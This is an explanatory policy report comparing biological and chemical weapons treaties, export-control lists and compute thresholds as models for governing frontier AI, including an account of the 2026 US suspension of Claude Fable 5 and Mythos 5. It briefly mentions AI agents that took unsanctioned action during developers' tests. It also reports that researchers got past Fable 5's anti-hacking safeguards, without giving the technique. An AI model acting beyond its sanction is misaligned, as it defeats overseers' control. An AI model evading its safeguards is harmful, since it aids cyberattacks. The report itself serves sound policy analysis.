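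### Negotiations in 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus and covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and international assistance. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

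The August 2026 session went better. By its end, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including nearly all the text on what future verification talks might cover. But the group had only five working days left, and Italy's ambassador warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

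A 2025 draft report proposed another working group to develop verification measures and consider whether to make them binding, so agreement on the draft would not put inspectors into laboratories. The draft also provides for a body to review science and technology. An open-ended criterion needs such a body because someone has to work out how it applies to each new technique.

The treaty's wider bargain slows these talks. Under Article X, members promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. Importing countries cite it to oppose export controls, while exporters insist on their right to refuse a sale. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute among the most contested issues of the August session. This is the hold-up problem that Koremenos and colleagues expected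 when states link issues. A few delegates have begun to ask openly whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X.

The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The group reports to a review conference in 2027, and the following one is due in 2032.

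### How the chemical convention adds lists and tonnages

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, combines the general purpose criterion with inspections. Under that criterion, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

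The treaty also sorts named chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them. The schedules and tonnage thresholds determine what governments must declare and which plants inspectors may routinely visit.

| Class of chemical | Peaceful use | Main limits and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | A state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
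| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest amounts | Declaration above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that amount |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Very wide | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year in most cases; inspection above 200 tonnes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. In 2023 it finished verifying the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

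Using a chemical as a weapon violates the Chemical Weapons Convention even if the chemical is not on any of the treaty's schedules. Chlorine is unscheduled because waterworks and factories everywhere need it. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, an attack that clearly violated the convention.

A ban limited to the chemicals listed in the schedules would not have covered the Novichok nerve agents, which the schedules did not name when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A woman who came across a discarded container of the agent died that summer. Under the convention's purpose criterion, the agent was a chemical weapon from the time somebody made it to poison people.

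Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had extended the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. From then on, states had to declare any plant that made the listed agents. In August 2020, Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight. The OPCW's laboratories identified a Novichok agent that was not among the new entries.

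Tonnage is a useful measure for chemicals because a military stockpile takes large plants and large deliveries of ingredients. It would work less well for bacteria, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock. Finished AI models have no sensible equivalent of tonnage, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and a single copy may be enough to do the harm.

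### A purpose test for AI models

If states copied Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and banned AI models "of types" that have no peaceful justification, the ban would cover almost no models. A model that tutors pupils and repairs software has a peaceful justification, even if one user in a million asks it for help with a pathogen. The criterion works for a flask because its owner generally keeps it for a particular project, whereas a developer provides a general-purpose model for whatever its customers want to do.

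A purpose test therefore applies to the user's project rather than to the model's existence. It would prohibit a novice from planning an attack with a chatbot's help, but it would not prohibit the chatbot or the textbooks the novice owned. It might prohibit a model that a military programme had trained only for weapons work. It would mostly allow more specialised biological design tools, since drug researchers use them too.

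Article I is harder to apply to someone who knowingly supplies a model for weapons work, because a model is neither a biological agent nor a toxin. It could count as equipment only if its maker designed it to use such agents for hostile purposes, which is not true of a general-purpose model. A state that uses AI to develop a biological weapon still breaks Article I, as it would with any other tool.

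Article III comes closer. It forbids members "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire the banned agents, which would cover a government that lent its best model to another country's weapons programme. But this clause covers only assistance to states, groups of states and international organisations. The article also forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists, but only transfers of the agents and weapons themselves. On a plain reading, neither clause forbids a government from helping a terrorist cell by lending it a model. The CWC avoids this gap by forbidding members to assist "anyone".

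Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention affects private companies by obliging each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" biological weapons development on its territory or under its control. A state would need to be able to stop a firm from customising a model for people the firm knew were making a weapon. It is much less clear that the article obliges a state to regulate a firm that sells access to millions of strangers. One could argue that testing models and making them refuse dangerous requests are now "necessary measures", but each government decides what is necessary, and the treaty has no court to correct it. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, strengthens the duty by requiring all states to outlaw assistance to terrorists who seek such weapons, but it still applies more clearly to a firm that knowingly helps them than to one that does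 so through carelessness.

### Flexible enough, or strained?

Bijl and colleagues consider the treaty's definition future-proof. They argue that AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons easier to develop all lead to a biological agent, which Article I covers if its holder has a hostile purpose. The Lieber Institute article also finds the treaty's scope broad enough. On this view, the weakness is the difficulty of proving intent, which a new definition would not solve.

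Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, calls the BWC's 1972 definitions "strained". A weapon may now begin as a series of steps involving data, design software, ordered DNA and rented laboratory time, spread over several countries. The treaty can prohibit the finished weapon but does little to control the activities that make it possible. Export controls help with some of these activities, notably through the shared lists of the Australia Group, a voluntary group of supplier countries. Giordano proposes adding a regularly updated annex to the BWC that describes suspicious processes and scales of work as well as agents.

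*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) proposes changing the definition to add digital systems and computer code to the list of banned equipment. This is meant to cover attacks such as the hacking of a DNA synthesiser. The new wording would still cover only code "designed to" cause the harm, so it would not cover a general-purpose model.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bijl and colleagues are right that Article I covers any pathogen that a malicious user makes with AI but, as Giordano points out, it applies only after the model has helped the user. Giordano's point matters more to an institution that wants to act before a model's release, and a broader definition of a weapon would not address it.

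Bijl and colleagues propose scoring laboratories on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency instead of trying to prove intent directly. Each facility would fall into one of four tiers, and the worst could face an investigation without anyone having to accuse a government of making weapons. ICAO's secretariat took a similar approach when it listed kinds of evidence for classifying flights. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can blur the line between an accident and a deliberate violation. A poor country's underfunded laboratory might also score badly for reasons unrelated to weapons.

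### When nobody has a hostile purpose

A purpose test cannot cover loss of control, which can happen without any hostile purpose. The developers whose agents took unsanctioned action during tests were trying to find out how those agents behaved. They could have justified their models on scientific, commercial and safety grounds, all peaceful and probably sincere. Bijl and colleagues' negligence indicator would fit such a case better than Article I does, because it concerns the precautions people took rather than their motives.

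States have sometimes banned an activity regardless of its purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet come into force, forbids all nuclear explosions, including those for digging canals or mines, because a peaceful explosion can yield the same knowledge as a weapons test. Under a similar ban on dangerous AI projects, inspectors would not have to judge intent. But a nuclear explosion is easy to define, and seismometers can detect it from another continent. To ban an AI system, negotiators would first have to describe it in terms that an inspector could check.

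## Lists of controlled items: export controls from missiles to AI models

Export officials have decades of experience describing dangerous things in terms that an inspector can check. Their control lists use technical parameters to define which goods, software and technology need an export licence. For example, the Australia Group of supplier countries asks its members to require a licence to export any fermenter that holds 20 litres or more and can grow dangerous microbes without leaking droplets into the air.

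This rule covers fermenters. Exporting one that fits the description triggers a duty to apply for a licence, which the government may refuse. An exporter can read the volume off a data sheet, and a customs officer can compare it with the machine in the crate. Nobody has to work out what the buyer wants the fermenter for until an application arrives. The volume threshold is a compromise between risk and trade. It was 100 litres until 2002, and a patient buyer can still grow a pathogen in an uncontrolled 15-litre vessel.

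Governments use catch-all controls against that buyer. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected user or use. The European Union's regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) requires a firm to get a licence to export the 15-litre vessel if the authorities have told it that the vessel may be intended for a biological weapon. A firm that learns of such a purpose on its own must report it. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Catch-all controls add a purpose test, much like that of the Biological Weapons Convention, to a list that defines items by measurable properties.

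### Supplier groups and the consensus rule

Three groups of governments draw up the main control lists outside the nuclear field. The Australia Group first met in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict trade in missiles, drones and their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods, including computers, lasers and sensors. None of the three groups is based on a treaty. Members promise to write the common list into national law, and each decides its own licence applications. China is not a member of any of them.

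All three groups change their lists by consensus, so one member can block an update. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and the MTCR. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar's members could agree on few substantial changes. By September 2024, Britain, France, Canada, the United States and several other countries had added closely matching controls on quantum computers and new chipmaking equipment to their national lists without waiting for consensus. These controls did not bind the members that had not adopted them.

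Consensus also makes mistakes slow to correct. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added to their control list tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", the programs that spies and criminals use to break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered the ordinary exchange of information about software flaws, which defenders depend on. The members did not agree on exemptions for this work until December 2017, and the United States' version of the controls did not take effect until 2022.

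### Five hundred kilograms over 300 kilometres

The MTCR's strictest controls apply to complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The founders took 500 kilograms as the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter in the smaller regions where a nuclear war might break out. Systems that fly as far with a lighter payload belong to a second category, in which governments have more discretion. The MTCR's list thus covers a domain, missiles and unmanned aircraft, and uses a capability threshold within it to determine how strictly members treat each system.

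A seller cannot avoid the threshold by advertising a heavy payload and a short range, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load. A simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of how much farther. A rocket's final speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass with full tanks to its mass with empty ones. If we ignore air resistance, and gravity while the engine burns, the range is roughly the square of that final speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity.

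A hypothetical missile weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, burns 1,750 kilograms of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres a second. With an 800-kilogram payload, its mass falls from 3,550 to 1,800 kilograms as the propellant burns, and it reaches about 1,560 metres a second and flies about 250 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram payload, it reaches about 1,780 metres a second and flies about 320 kilometres. The missile is therefore above the MTCR threshold, even if its brochure gives only the 250-kilometre range.

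MTCR members must therefore take this trade-off into account. They must also calculate range with full tanks and ignore external restrictions, such as a short-range radio link. The United States and China argued about this in the early 1990s, when American officials accused China of supplying Pakistan with the M-11, a missile that China considered below the limits. In 1994 China accepted the American interpretation and agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

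Drones caused a harder dispute. Among unmanned aircraft, the founders worried most about cruise missiles, which can be used only once. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a reusable propeller-driven drone that can carry about 1,700 kilograms, easily exceeds both limits, so members were supposed to refuse sales of it almost as firmly as sales of a ballistic missile, even to allies. American manufacturers complained that China was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down, such as Jordan. Defenders of the rule answered that a large drone can also deliver a warhead, and that other members would make exceptions for their own products if the United States did.

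The United States proposed easing the rule for slower drones but could not get consensus. In July 2020 it said it would treat those with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as belonging to the second category. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review sales of large drones as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft. The MTCR's text had not changed, but each member applies the list itself, so a government that cannot change a threshold can reinterpret it. The other members can do little except object or do the same.

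### Computers by the million operations

The payload limit has lasted almost forty years because the weight of a crude warhead does not depend on progress in civilian industry. Limits on computer speed became outdated much faster. From 1991 the United States and its allies rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The formula combined the speeds of a machine's processors and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. American officials at first defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 Mtops or more, and the Clinton administration soon raised the threshold to 1,500.

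In 1995 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier, of about fifty countries, included China, India, Israel and Russia. The speeds above which computers needed an individual licence for export to this tier rose as follows.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (Mtops) | Limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
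| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years. Officials raised it repeatedly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, surrounded by tanks and told viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon. Congress had slowed the updates by requiring a 180-day wait before any increase in the threshold for notifying the government of sales could take effect. In 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days.

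Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who studied the controls for the US government in 1995, explained that such a limit can work only if it is above the performance of machines too common to control and below the performance that some dangerous military task requires. Once common machines can do the task, no limit can work. Common machines were becoming more powerful, which narrowed the range of workable limits, and buyers could also link many small, uncontrolled computers together. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the whole system ineffective.

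Wassenaar's members then changed the metric, and the United States adopted the new one in April 2006. "Adjusted peak performance" counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which are typical of scientific simulation. Each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which are used in specialised supercomputers, or by 0.3 for all others, and the results are added together. The initial limit was 0.75, so a machine built from non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations a second.

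The new metric separated supercomputers from shop-bought machines better than the old one, but its limit also became outdated. By 2018 the limit had risen to 29. A single Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020, would have scored almost four times the 2006 limit. The metric had also become less relevant, because it doesn't count calculations with shorter numbers, which developers mostly use to train AI models. Someone therefore needs the authority to raise a fixed limit on a schedule, and someone also has to check whether what it measures still corresponds to the danger.

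### Chip limits and the products designed around them

In October 2022 the United States added an entry for AI chips to its control list and restricted their sale to China. The entry set limits on two parameters, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The second is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

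Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the revised controls. The H20 calculated slowly but had fast memory, which suits running trained models. In April 2025 officials used an "is informed" letter to require a licence for the H20, then said in July that they would grant licences.

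Because the government had published the limits, Nvidia's engineers could design chips that fell just below them. The company was obeying the law, and the rules kept its best products out of China for a time. But after each redesign, officials had to choose between changing the parameters and using a catch-all control.

### Model weights enter the list and leave it

The United States added model weights to its control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold also given in a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold for control would have risen as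 open models improved. The entry thus included the lower limit described by Goodman and his colleagues.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement, whose form was unclear, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explained. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which made the rescission, confirmed that the government had never enforced the rule. Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but officials did not use it when they decided to stop two models.

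### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

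On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

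The two sides described the danger differently. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the warning. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known.

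Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too. These are the company's own results, but they raise the question Goodman and his colleagues asked about computers, which is whether buyers can get the same capability from an uncontrolled product. If they can, controlling one product does little to keep the capability from them.

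On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. In his letter he reserved the right to change that list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, it did so after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

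### A catch-all without a published parameter

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two authorities. One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, a catch-all for items that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

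No published parameter triggered the order. The letter named the two models and cited no amount of training computation, test score or list entry. It did not explain which military intelligence use the models served, and it covered all foreign nationals although the regulation is about particular countries. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for the missing criteria in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, and what would make them lift the order.

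It is also doubtful whether giving someone access to a model is an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably receives such a release, but a customer only sends questions to a server and gets answers back, without seeing the weights or the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rules do not treat potential access to technology as a release, and they exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports.

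The government could reply that a model's answers can transfer its capability, because a rival can collect them in huge numbers and train its own model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, yet object code is exempt. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. That would support controlling those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was the point in dispute. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

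The letter treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although only Fable 5 had strong safeguards. The MTCR's method would give the same result, because it rates a missile by its inherent capability and disregards limits added from outside. Under that method, every version of a powerful model would need a licence, however restricted, and developers would lose one reason to build safeguards. If officials instead rate the restricted version, they have to judge how well its safeguards work and reassess them whenever somebody finds a way around them.

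### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a different trigger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't define that term and tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

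The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. The threshold is a measured capability, but a developer without access to the classified material cannot check its own model against it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general launch came after the administration approved it in July. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen a competitor placed under controls. Those controls were legally separate from the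 framework, but the threat of them made the framework harder to refuse.

### Speed and predictability

The case for such discretion is that a government may have only hours to act. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, sets out the argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. No group that decides by consensus could have acted that quickly. A published numerical threshold might not have helped either, because the officials were alarmed by a newly found way around the safeguards, which changed neither the model's size nor the computation used to train it.

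Without a published criterion, companies cannot tell what will trigger an order or what will end it. Anthropic objected that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, no developer could release a new frontier model. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Defense Department was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was a reprisal, but both sides could have tested that suspicion against a published criterion.

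Even published export rules can change abruptly, because American law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security amend them without prior notice or public comment. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension of one rule by two months on the day the suspension was due to end.

Governments could recover some of the predictability without giving up speed. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Officials could refer to such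 a scale in a public rule, though they would be unlikely to want the companies to do the scoring.

An international institution would need these limits even more than a national government does. The June order cut off users in every country, though no foreign government had a vote on it, and according to Axios, allies lost a tool for their own cyber defence. States that might be affected by such an order are unlikely to give an international body the power to halt models by sending a letter without an explanation, and states with leading developers would be unlikely to submit to that power.

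### Files and remote access

List-based controls work best on items that are hard to make and must be physically shipped across borders. Officials can count missiles, weigh them and stop them at a port, and a buyer who obtains one cannot simply copy it. Software is easy to copy and can cross borders without being shipped. Until the late 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, mainly according to key length. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. The government removed most of the controls in 2000.

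Model weights are much larger files than PGP, and a developer that keeps them on guarded servers can still prevent copying. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. American export rules also exempt software that its maker has made widely available. In the worst case, a list would restrict a company that keeps its model behind filters but not one that gives away an equally capable model.

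Hosted models create the reverse problem. The weights stay where they are, while "access to capability", as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* puts it, crosses borders. The Commerce Department had long treated remote computing as a service outside its rules. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a 2009 official opinion that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control because, according to Rozenshtein, existing law did not clearly cover it.

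In November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to remote use of chips without redefining an export. Its new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an end-use control, meaning that the licence requirement depends on what the buyer will do with the item. A customer in China uses the chips remotely, but someone still has to ship them to the data centre, and officials can stop that shipment. Officials have no such shipment to stop when the customer rents a finished model that runs on servers in the United States.

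## Triggers based on training compute

Most proposals for governing frontier models apply while a developer is training a model or planning to train one. They rely on a compute threshold, a trigger set at a specific amount of training computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Governments worry about what a model can do, since computation is harmless by itself, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

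### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for compute as a substitute. Researchers have observed that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Compute is therefore three steps removed from risk, and none of the steps is exact. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example from the development of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² operations.

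Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk but prefer it for practical reasons. Training runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. A government can then require strong security before there are any weights to steal. Calculating the total costs almost nothing, and a company that rents out chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or training data. Cheating is also difficult, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, whereas on a test it can simply make the model do badly.

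Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most universities and small firms would fall below a threshold in that range.

### Estimating a training run

A common approximation for the compute used to train a language model is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

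According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, leading models at the time used around 15 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on that much text would take

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would take

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

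That is well above the European threshold but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used.

An inspector can check the result against the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Training the smaller model would therefore take about 3,300 of these chips ten weeks, and training the larger one would take about 19,000 chips the same time. Real runs need more chips because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

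So far this check is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments rely on the figures developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them or discover undeclared runs.

Governments also differ on what to count. The EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, called pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total in 2024 and measuring it for every modified version would be very burdensome. That advice is now outdated because developers put much more compute into the later training that teaches models to reason.

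### The same capability for a tenth of the compute

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that, for language models and image classifiers, these improvements were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves at that rate. It falls to a tenth after

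9 × log₂10 ≈ 9 × 3.32 ≈ 30 months.

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the compute needed to match a given model has kept halving about every nine months since then, a developer in December 2026 can match a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in June 2024 with only 10²⁴. The time this tenfold drop takes depends heavily on the assumed rate. It is 20 months if the halving time is six months, and 40 months if it is a year.

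Heim and Koessler explain why regulators might raise thresholds, even though this seems to show that they should fall. A dollar buys about twice as much compute every 2.1 years, so a low threshold soon covers firms that can't afford the paperwork. Evaluators may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless, and society may get better at coping with the dangerous ones. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a given level of danger and too low to single out the leading developers. Negotiators have to decide which of these two purposes they want it to serve before choosing how to update it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as a threshold of the second kind, meant to rise so that it affects only a few systems.

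### The European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

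These duties have applied since August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can change the threshold on its own initiative by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. France and Germany pressed it to raise the threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April it had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers'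 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which calls the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026 (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). American officials in the 1990s could blame Congress for slow updates to the limits on computer exports, but the Commission has the power to act itself. It has hesitated because raising the threshold releases some developers from their duties and lowering it burdens others.

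### American laws and treaty proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the threshold in laws they enacted in late 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York amended its act in March 2026 to match California's wording, and that a draft federal bill in the House of Representatives uses the same definition.

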